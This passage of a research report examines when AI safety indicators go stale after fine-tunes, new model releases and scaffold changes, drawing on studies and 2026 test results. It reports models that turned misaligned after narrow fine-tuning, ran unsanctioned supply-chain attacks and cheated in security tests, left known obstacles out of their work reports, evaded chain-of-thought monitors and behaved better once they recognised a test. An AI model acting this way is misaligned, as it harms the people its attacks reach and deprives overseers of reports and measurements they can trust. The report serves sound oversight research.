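Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also built a release gate, a program that blocks a release unless every required piece of evidence has a valid signature and matches the current version. They tried to get past it in nine ways, including expired evidence, an edited test result and a result that the model's own developers had signed. The gate blocked eight attempts but missed a change to the groups of people compared in a fairness test, because nobody had listed those groups as an input. In a replay of real commits, the gate also allowed all 1,237 in which the researchers had found stale results. Better signatures and version numbers therefore can't compensate for an incomplete list of inputs.

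The researchers simulated spot checks that reran a random 10% of reused results and added each missing dependency they found. These checks reduced the number of commits with stale results by at most 22%, because new files kept introducing new omissions. The reduction was up to 55% when a project began listing all its imported code automatically after the first discovery, and 87% when it did so from the start.

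Finding a missing dependency can also take too long when releases are infrequent. If engineers rerun a random 10% of results at each release, and a missing dependency affects one result each time, they need 29 releases to have a 95% chance of finding it. At one release every 49 days, this would take almost four years. It would be better to rerun the few results that a safety argument relies on most at every release.

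The study has important limits. The researchers tried to rerun 40 of the affected stages before and after the change, but only three gave usable comparisons, and the result changed in one of them. The 1.2% estimate is therefore based mainly on their reading of the code. Many public projects are coursework or hobbies, and a commit is not a release. The analysis also can't detect every dependency, so the true rate of stale results may be higher.

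The 3.3% figure counts outdated results from software, so it can't be read as the share of indicators a re-audit would miss. An indicator can also fail because its threshold no longer fits or because people have stopped doing something the argument assumes. Still, this is the closest available measurement of how often an incremental method keeps something it should have rechecked. It suggests that companies should generate lists of dependencies automatically where they can, and include the software environment. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be for the scaffold to record every prompt, tool, permission and model version it loads.

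### Surveys, interviews and a user study

Studies of engineers are mostly about how they do change impact analysis and how much effort it takes. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) is based on 97 valid responses from people in 28 countries, who worked in 16 fields and used 47 safety standards. They most often did the analysis entirely by hand, and their most frequently reported problem was insufficient tool support. No commercial tool was used for every type of evidence.

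*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016), by Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, reports that engineers spent an estimated average of 50 to 100 hours a year on change impact analysis. The estimate is based on 14 interviews in Sweden and India about one industrial automation system. The effort varied considerably between project phases, and the researchers found it hard to separate from other development work. In a working year of 1,700 hours, it would take about 3% to 6% of an engineer's time. If an AI company allowed the same number of hours and released a new version every 49 days, each engineer would have about 7 to 13 hours per release. This is only a rough comparison, because retraining a model can put far more claims in doubt than a typical change to an automation system.

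*Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System* (Borg, Wnuk and colleagues, 2017) later tested a tool at a process automation company. When somebody reports a fault, the tool uses engineers' responses to similar past reports to suggest which documents and other items the repair might affect. In a simulation with 12 years of reports, its first ten suggestions included about 40% of the items that were actually affected, so engineers would still need to search for the rest themselves. Two development teams on different continents then used the tool in their work, and developers said in interviews that they found it valuable.

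*Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Agrawal, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to testing a re-audit. The researchers developed SAFA, a tool that compares an approved version of a system with a new one. It arranges requirements, design documents, code and other items in trees and highlights differences that might affect the safety case. In a user study with software that coordinates small drones, SAFA helped people identify changes that could affect safety. However, the task was to find relevant changes, and a person who does this correctly can still overlook an indicator whose data the change has made stale.

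No published study seems to have measured how many indicators engineers miss after a change, with or without a tool. Researchers could measure this by taking safety arguments with working indicators, making changes whose effects they already know, and asking engineers which indicators to keep, restart, redefine, retire or add. To be 95% confident that a method misses fewer than 5% of affected indicators, they would need to test it on 59 affected indicators and find no misses. Changing the constructed coding agent's model and scaffold affected five elements, so they would need about a dozen changes of that size.

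## Experiments on fine-tunes, new releases and changed scaffolds

Tracing rules mark every claim about a retrained model's behaviour for recheck, and only experiments can show how many of those rechecks are unnecessary. Researchers have begun to measure how much fine-tunes, new releases and changed scaffolds affect safety test results.

Auditors first have to decide how large a shift matters. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Forecasting* that statistical significance is too low a bar, because with 200 paired test questions a shift of about half a percentage point can be significant. They count a fine-tune as harmful only if the shift is both significant and larger than the drift that harmless training causes in the same model. Auditors could use the second condition when deciding whether an indicator's data are stale.

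### Fine-tunes

In 2023, researchers found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, made it comply with more harmful requests. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that later teams have seen the same effect in several families of open models.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a model on code with security holes, and it began to give misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers were misaligned on 8 questions the researchers had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. An auditor who inspected only the code would have found no difference between the two datasets.

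The 2026 paper also offers an explanation, a pattern of internal activity that was shared by four unrelated training subjects and existed in the model before any fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. If this explanation is right, a bad fine-tune probably disturbs many indicators at once.

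Fine-tuning may not affect all safety indicators equally. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately because a single rate shows how misaligned a model is but not in what way. The payment company from the earlier example needs to know whether its fine-tuned assistant proposes more harmful changes to code, and a general misalignment score might not show this.

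*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Twelve models are too few to estimate a rate (the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 48%), but the result shows that a narrow fine-tune can leave broad behaviour intact. Larger models were more susceptible. Stopping training earlier avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Because the training recipe matters as well as the data, a manifest for a fine-tune should record the learning rate and the stopping point.

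Medical fine-tunes are closer to what companies do than fine-tunes on insecure code, which is an artificial choice of training data. Two studies compare medical fine-tunes with the models they came from. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) measures the share of unsafe answers to high-risk medical questions, and *JMedEthicBench* (2026) scores the safety of conversations in Japanese, with higher scores being better.

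| Original model and fine-tune | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraMedical | Unsafe answers | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, another medical fine-tune | Unsafe answers | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned counterpart | Unsafe answers | 20.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, II-Medical-8B | Safety score | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, II-Medical-32B-Preview | Safety score | 6.40 | 4.85 |

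The fine-tunes in the first two rows start from the same model and train it for the same field. One would invalidate almost any indicator based on the old model's data. The other raises the rate by only 3.2 percentage points, but that still triples it and would breach a 2% threshold.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tests models as controllers of a care robot, reports a quite different result for UltraMedical. It found UltraMedical consistently safer than the original model, while three other medical fine-tunes (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe. The two studies may have used different sizes of UltraMedical, but their results more likely conflict because they test different kinds of harm. If so, a good result on one safety test doesn't justify keeping the old data for an indicator that measures something else.

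Small differences in training procedure can also change safety results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisingly large variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. Chen and colleagues trained four models on ordinary chat data and on a random half of it. The half was a control to test whether less data alone reduces misalignment, but on three of the models it gave the worst result of the four dataset versions compared. A company that repeats a training run with minor adjustments should treat the result as a new configuration, even if it considers the adjustments routine.

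### New releases

Successive releases from one developer give a cleaner comparison when the same people run the same test on each. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this with three OpenAI models in September 2026. It put them through a simulated security exercise and recorded whether they attacked software outside the agreed scope. The first row below shows the results, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on.

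| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI: runs with a complete unsanctioned supply-chain attack | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI: runs with cheating on cyber tests | 11.4% | 12.6% | Not reported |
| OpenAI: higher-severity flags in about 54,000 coding tasks | Not reported | 73 | 34 |
| AISI: completed runs that took over a hardened network | Not reported | 0% | 100% |

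From Sol to Astra, the rate in the first row rose more than fourfold, while the number of flags in the third row fell by half. Those flags come from a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding work, and they are part of the reason OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. The two results could both be correct, because AISI gave the models an offensive security task and switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity, whereas OpenAI's tasks were mostly everyday programming. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that even within the simulation, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. Judging a release "safer" overall therefore doesn't justify keeping the data for any particular indicator.

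The cheating test came closest to a null result. AISI published it in July 2026, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. In a sample of that size, chance can move the rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so the figures for GPT-5.5 and Sol show no sign of a real change. A company that kept using its GPT-5.4 data for the next two releases would have been roughly right about cheating, but it could not have known this beforehand. Over the second of those releases, the attack rate rose from 0% to 6.3%.

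Claims that a model is unable to do something can fail more abruptly, and DeepMind's argument about scheming depends on such a claim. The last row of the table comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network where the model has to gain administrative control and no route has been planted for it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Sol never succeeded, Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no security team, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. These conditions limit what the test shows about real companies, but the results still undermine any safety argument that cited Sol's failures as evidence of what the next model could not do.

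Once both Astra models scored 100%, the success rate could no longer show improvement. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the cost fell from $429 to $168. If a safety argument assumed that defenders would have a full day to notice an intruder, that assumption would have failed for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though its success rate was the same.

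GPT-6.2 differed little from GPT-6 on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, as the version number suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI's system card, lists the exceptions. The new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also less resistant in places to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), so OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests. An auditor who kept all the indicator data because the release was minor would have been right about most of the indicators but missed these changes.

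The tests also change between releases. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with those in its latest cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Its comparison figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models. Within three weeks of publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected its results on one health benchmark because of a misconfiguration and replaced some of its alignment evaluations with updated versions. A company that copied an indicator's threshold from Sol's card can't compare that number directly with Astra's, and needs both models' results on the same version of the test.

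### When the measuring instrument weakens

Some releases change how well an indicator detects the behaviour it counts. Many safety indicators rely on a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitorability is how well such a monitor can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol and that it sometimes evaded monitoring when testers instructed it to in adversarial tests. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from such tests and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall.

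A count of detected events equals the true number multiplied by the share that the monitor detects. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of one model's violations and records 73. If the next model commits just as many but the monitor catches only 37% of them, it will record 34. Those are the two flag counts from OpenAI's simulation, so the drop there could in principle come entirely from weaker detection. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, so the improvement is probably at least partly real, but we can't tell from the flag count alone how much of it is.

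Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, causes a similar problem. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, its measured failure rate is 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 7.9%, and an indicator with a threshold of 8% turns from red to green although the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed. At 90%, the measured rate would be 1%, a tenth of the true rate.

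The real effect could be larger or smaller, because a model that recognises a test may still behave the same way. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its supply-chain results and did not claim to know the direction of the error.

The usual remedy after a release is to restart the data, but here the new figures would come from a less reliable monitor, so the monitor needs to be tested on the new model first. In the earlier example of a coding agent, three of the five original indicators would be in doubt after a release like this: the attempt rate, the monitor's miss rate and the legibility of the agent's reasoning. Legibility is easy to misjudge, since a reviewer may find a transcript clear even though it leaves out something important. The indicator for sandbox images would be unaffected, since it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

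### Changed scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is probably the largest test of how scaffolds affect safety scores. Gringras gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses on four benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and appropriate refusals. The ReAct scaffold let the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. The multi-agent scaffold added a critic, which was the same model with different instructions. The map-reduce scaffold split each question into parts, sent them to separate calls of the model, and used a final call to combine the answers.

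The share of safe responses was 75.9% without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Gringras had set a margin of 2 percentage points in advance, and both of these scaffolds stayed within it. Map-reduce lowered the share to 68.6%. The averages conceal a lot of variation between models:

| Model | Safe without a scaffold | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
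| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

A company with one model is interested in a single row of the table. Adding a critic to catch unsafe answers increased GPT-5.2's unsafe responses by about 15%. The rows are also averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration separately, and the table supports his conclusion.

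Much of the damage from map-reduce may be an artefact of the test. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. In a separate experiment with 220 matched questions, changing from multiple choice to open answers raised the share of non-sycophantic responses from 33.7% to 53.3%, with no change to the model. Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, so even this gap may not reflect a difference in behaviour. The old scores are out of date either way, but the company should reconsider the scaffold if the model has become less safe, and repair the test if it no longer measures the same thing.

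The study did not test scaffolds that give a model memory, outside tools or new permissions, which are the changes most likely to break an assumption about an agent. Opus 4.6 helped to build the test software and was also one of the models tested, but map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when Opus 4.6 was excluded. Gringras cites a study of 750 tasks for embodied agents in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. The small average effects he found for ReAct and the critic may therefore not carry over to agents that act in the world.

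Capability scores can change much more. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, the ARC Prize Foundation scored Astra at 62.7% with one harness (the scaffold used for a test) and 99.9% with another on the same day in September 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* mentions persistent memory as one of the setup differences that can affect such results. These scores don't directly measure safety, but a claim that a model can't do something needs to specify the scaffold. AISI has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes its measured capability, so the claim should also specify the computing budget, which is easy to leave out of a configuration record.

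### Predicting which updates are safe to skip

None of these experiments tested a rule for deciding which updates don't need a re-audit. Chen and colleagues came closest by trying to predict from the training data whether a fine-tune would make a model misbehave. They combined 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, into more than 5,000 questions. The test cases used the five strongest models, with datasets held out from the forecasting method.

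Each forecasting method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. A company that asks a chatbot whether the training data look safe would therefore learn very little. The paper's own method scored 0.801. It starts with a language model's ratings of how coherently and how broadly the data push towards a kind of misbehaviour, then adds the usual rate of that misbehaviour and how prone to it the model being trained already is.

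The method was right 69.7% of the time on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, which is well above chance but still weak as a rule for skipping tests. About 22% of the original test cases were harmful. If the method is wrong equally often on harmful and harmless cases, it would clear 61% of the original cases without a test, and about 11% of the cleared cases would be harmful. It would miss three in ten of the harmful cases. Chen and colleagues also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used their forecasts to filter training data, the models trained on the filtered data did better on such questions in most cases, but showed no clear benefit in a test with open conversations.

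Other methods look at the gradient of each training example, the direction in which it pushes the model's weights. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) separated insecure code from closely matched secure code with a score of up to 0.865 on the same scale. But it compared the examples with harmful outputs that emerged after fine-tuning, so it may be less useful against a failure nobody has seen yet. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested something closer to a safety screen, choosing the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. In one condition this cut the success rate of harmful requests from 83% to 54.2%, but in every condition more than half still succeeded. A company that approved its data with this screen would have released a model with badly weakened refusals.

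How useful an imperfect forecast is depends on how often real updates do harm. These experiments show that small changes can matter, but they don't measure how often that happens in deployment. The 22% in Chen and colleagues' test reflects the datasets they built, most of which deliberately contained misbehaviour. If only 5% of a company's fine-tunes were harmful, the same forecaster would clear about two-thirds of all its fine-tunes, and only about 2% of those cleared would be harmful, which some companies might accept.

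A company could measure how often the forecaster clears harmful updates by running its full set of safety tests after every update and recording which updates the forecaster would have cleared without testing. If 59 cleared updates in a row proved harmless, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of cleared updates are harmful. If the forecaster cleared 61% of updates and the company made an update every 49 days, this would take about 13 years. A provider that hosts fine-tunes for thousands of customers could collect the same evidence in weeks.

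## Audit schedules and triggers compared with release dates

Forecasts of which updates are harmless are still too unreliable to act on, so companies need another rule for when to recheck their indicators. A trigger is an event or date that requires someone to repeat part or all of an audit. Calendar triggers fall due after a fixed time, such as a year, whether or not anything has changed, while change triggers follow an event, such as a new model version. Laws and standards use both, but most require developers to retest the system or update a report, and few require anyone to check whether the indicators still work.

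UL 4600's prompt to reconsider SPIs after a software update is the clearest exception. A newer specification from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, is *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), which combines calendar and change triggers.

| Rule | Trigger | What somebody has to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETSI TS 104 008 | Regular reviews, model updates, data drift, performance anomalies | Measurements, compared with thresholds |
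| US change control plans for medical devices | Each modification the plan covers | The tests in the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification | The check that the system meets the law |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Six months for the most capable models, or a change that undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | The report on the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | An independent audit |
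| UL 4600 | A software update | Consideration of whether the SPIs need updating |

### Continuous auditing under the ETSI specification

A provider that follows the ETSI specification first collects every requirement that applies to its system, from laws to promises made to customers. It turns these into risks, metrics and thresholds that software can track. Assessment then runs in cycles. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains that each cycle gathers evidence such as logs, test results and data samples, compares it with the thresholds, and updates a record of whether the system conforms. If the provider fixes a problem, later cycles measure whether the fix worked.

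In Help Net Security's account, every cycle follows the same steps, from measurement to reporting, whether it starts on a schedule or after an event. The provider chooses the metrics and thresholds before the first cycle, so a model update triggers new measurements but not necessarily a review of whether the metrics are still appropriate.

This could miss problems with the coding agent from the earlier example. On the day the agent gets a new model and scaffold, its tasks start to run for up to 8 hours. The indicator for the old one-hour limit would soon breach its threshold, and somebody would investigate. The attempt rate would also be updated, but with data from a monitor that nobody had tested on the new model. The cycle would produce no data on permissions that carry over between tasks, because the company has no metric for them. To catch all three problems, the company would have to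 go back to choosing metrics whenever the configuration changes.

Some of ETSI's event triggers also depend on the indicators. A company can see a model update in its configuration records, but it will notice data drift or a performance anomaly only if a metric shows the change. If a scaffold change moves the logs that the metric uses, the company could miss the problem and not start an audit. A version change is therefore a safer trigger for a re-audit, and anomalies can serve as additional triggers.

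The specification lets a provider assess itself or give outside auditors access to its reports and evidence. Either way, the provider chooses the metrics. An outside auditor who looks only at the results could confirm that every metric is within its threshold without noticing that one is missing.

### Laws on planned and unplanned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices with AI get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. It also sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining and testing each modified version, including the results the version must achieve. The plan also includes an impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each modification and of all of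 them combined. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol.

Such a plan mainly obliges the manufacturer to test the device again. It would also cover the indicators if the protocol listed, for each type of modification, which indicators keep their data and which restart. The payment company could write an entry for its fine-tunes that requires engineers to restart the count of harmful proposals and recheck how often they actually read the changes. Its engineers would then trace the effects once, before the first fine-tune, instead of under pressure at every release. The entry would not help if the supplier replaced the base model, because nobody would have planned for that.

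The EU's AI Act distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some systems used in hiring, must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

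This trigger is partly circular because a provider must find out that a change affected compliance before it knows that it must reassess compliance. If the provider relies on indicators that the change has made outdated, it could conclude in good faith that the modification was not substantial.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to requiring a re-audit, because its trigger covers the safety argument as well as the model. Developers who sign it must state when their reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. They must update their report on the model when something materially undermines those reasons, such as further training or access to new tools. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed. But a developer could meet these duties with new test results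 without checking whether its field indicators still fit.

Illinois's SB 315 sets a simpler calendar trigger by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. Its usefulness for indicators will depend on what the auditors examine. If they check only whether a developer followed its own procedures, they could approve a developer whose procedures never mention indicators.

Annual audits can still catch changes that have no specific date. Engineers at the payment company might gradually stop reading the assistant's changes, which would make the assumption false without a release to set off a change trigger. A yearly audit could find the problem within a year.

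A company with good audit triggers may still not know how to measure what it should. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises AI 800-4, a report in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found no validated methods, agreed metrics or standard processes for monitoring AI after deployment. In live operation, companies rarely have enough correct answers to compare a model's outputs with. They also lack a standard way to detect drift in systems whose outputs vary between runs, and a shared definition of an incident.

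Gauci sees a gap between these findings and the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to set up monitoring and feed the results into their risk management. A provider could write a monitoring plan that satisfies the Act on paper before anyone has validated a method for carrying it out. The NIST report also notes that model suppliers, companies that deploy models, and application developers each have different information. The payment company may therefore not know that its supplier has changed something, in which case the change would not trigger a re-audit.

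*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools for monitoring and auditing machine learning in use. Some of these systems can automatically block an update if the model misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable history. But the tools rarely connect what happens in operation with the records of how developers built the model and who is accountable for it. Few studies tested them in realistic production settings or over long periods. The reviewers' initial agreement on which full texts to include was low, so the selection involved a lot of judgement and may not give a complete picture.

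### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

OpenAI uses a model's capabilities as one trigger. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also wants tests that can keep pace with models it updates without full retraining, and that it can reopen a safety assessment when new data appear. Those data could include field data from an indicator, but this provision sets no date or event that requires a new assessment.

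In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a second set of triggers. A model goes through three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), each move to the next stage requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

This is a sensible trigger, because a move between stages can change the configuration even if nobody retrains the model. The model is isolated from the internet during research, but once staff start using it, it can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment, so it tests alignment and monitorability before the move. Before a public release, it also reviews the monitors' alerts from internal use for changes in the model's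 behaviour.

The monitorability tests are probably the closest a developer has publicly come to re-auditing an indicator, because they check whether the instrument still works on the new model. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, mentions a related OpenAI publication from October 2026 that describes tests of monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors. Such tests could supply new data for an indicator like the coding company's limit on missed attempts. But OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of its indicators with the claims they serve, or a record of which ones it kept, restarted or redefined for a given release.

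Such a list could refer to a written safety argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November document, adds that OpenAI accepts that its safety case process slows releases.

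OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit Californian and EU rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that updates are required when a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, and that the framework itself gets a formal review at least every 12 months. The annual review is about the policy, so a company could complete it on time without looking at any indicators.

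By 1 December 2026, OpenAI's leaders had proposed that all AI companies be required to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

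Perplexity would make a poor trigger for re-auditing indicators. It measures only how well the underlying model predicts text, so giving an agent a memory or a new tool would not change it. Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave without improving its predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The additional tests would have to detect all of these changes.

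Anthropic's scaling policy relies on risk reports. Barrett and colleagues cite two reviews by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. The first review is from October 2025, and the second, on Claude Opus 4.6, is from March 2026. About five months between reviews is much better than a year, but a report on sabotage covers only one part of a model's safety argument, and a new report doesn't necessarily mean that anyone reconsidered the indicators.

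### Validity limits for DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends tailoring re-evaluation triggers to the particular safety argument. The reviewers want a developer to state how long its safety case should hold and what would invalidate it sooner. For example, they say that model updates, jumps in capability and changes in where the developer uses the model should lead to a new evaluation. They also ask for measurable limits tied to the model version, deployment context and capability thresholds, and for monitoring that can detect when something has undermined the case.

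The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes a rule for applying one model's test results to later models. DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous, which leaves a safety margin. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular round of tests will not reach the dangerous level either.

Whether such a margin is large enough depends on how quickly capabilities grow. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on AISI's hardened network, but its successor, the next release, did not. That is a good reason to test every new version instead of waiting for the next scheduled round, though it doesn't show that DeepMind's margin is too small, because the result involved a different developer and a different ability.

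The reviewers also object that DeepMind will be trying to improve abilities that, according to its safety case, the model lacks, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful. An argument about a power supply doesn't have this problem, since nobody is trying to make the power supply less reliable. The reviewers want DeepMind to explain in the safety case why it should stay valid despite the work on these abilities.

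The limits would be hard to set. The reviewers judged that only two of DeepMind's five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim that Gemini lacks the necessary stealth, and that two others were weak evidence against that claim. This is a problem for the most obvious limit, a certain number of passes on the five tests. The reviewers also warn that stealth tests are useful only for a limited time, because a sufficiently stealthy model would defeat them. A model that had exceeded the limit could then produce the same scores as one that had not, so the limit would need other evidence too.

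The safety case is also too vague for some triggers to work. It covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Nobody can tell when the scope has changed unless the safety case defines it. DeepMind's assumption about human oversight is also vague. The reviewers expect people to trust AI systems more over time and check them less, and companies to relax permissions to move faster. Such changes could count as triggers only if the safety case described who reviews what.

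The reviewers could not determine whether DeepMind used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or meant it only as research. Their recommendations therefore address what a deployment case should contain. They have not tested whether the proposed triggers would catch a harmful change.

### Audit intervals and OpenAI's release dates

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its main releases in that period came between 28 and 77 days apart, with an average of about 53 days. The company kept releasing models after that, although it also paused some of its work:

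| Date | OpenAI's release or decision |
| --- | --- |
| 11 December 2025 | Releases GPT-5.2 |
| 18 August 2026 | Announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest planned run |
| 3 September 2026 | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra, the fifth main release after GPT-5.2 |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 5 November 2026 | Introduces GPT-6 Cyber |
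| 16 November 2026 | Signs agreements with four outside assessors |

The date for GPT-6 Cyber comes from OpenAI's *Safety* news page. The model followed Astra by 63 days, but it is specialised for cybersecurity, so it isn't part of the main release series. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Rosalind, a life sciences model, and GPT-6.2 Astra.

An annual audit would cover about seven main releases at the average pace. If a customer adopted each one immediately, the auditors would find one model in use and six that had been adopted and replaced since their last visit. A release that made an indicator stale would go unnoticed for six months on average, and about three more releases would come out in that time.

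Shorter intervals help, but most of them still span more than one release:

| Activity | Time | Main releases at one every 53 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual audit | 12 months | About 6.9 |
| Updated model report under the EU code | 6 months | About 3.4 |
| Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI | 4 months | About 2.3 |
| External review of DeepMind's safety case | 3 months | About 1.7 |

The last two rows show how long the work takes. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, one of the four outside assessors, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. If OpenAI keeps releasing models at its average pace, the assessors could still be writing about one model when customers are using the model released two versions later.

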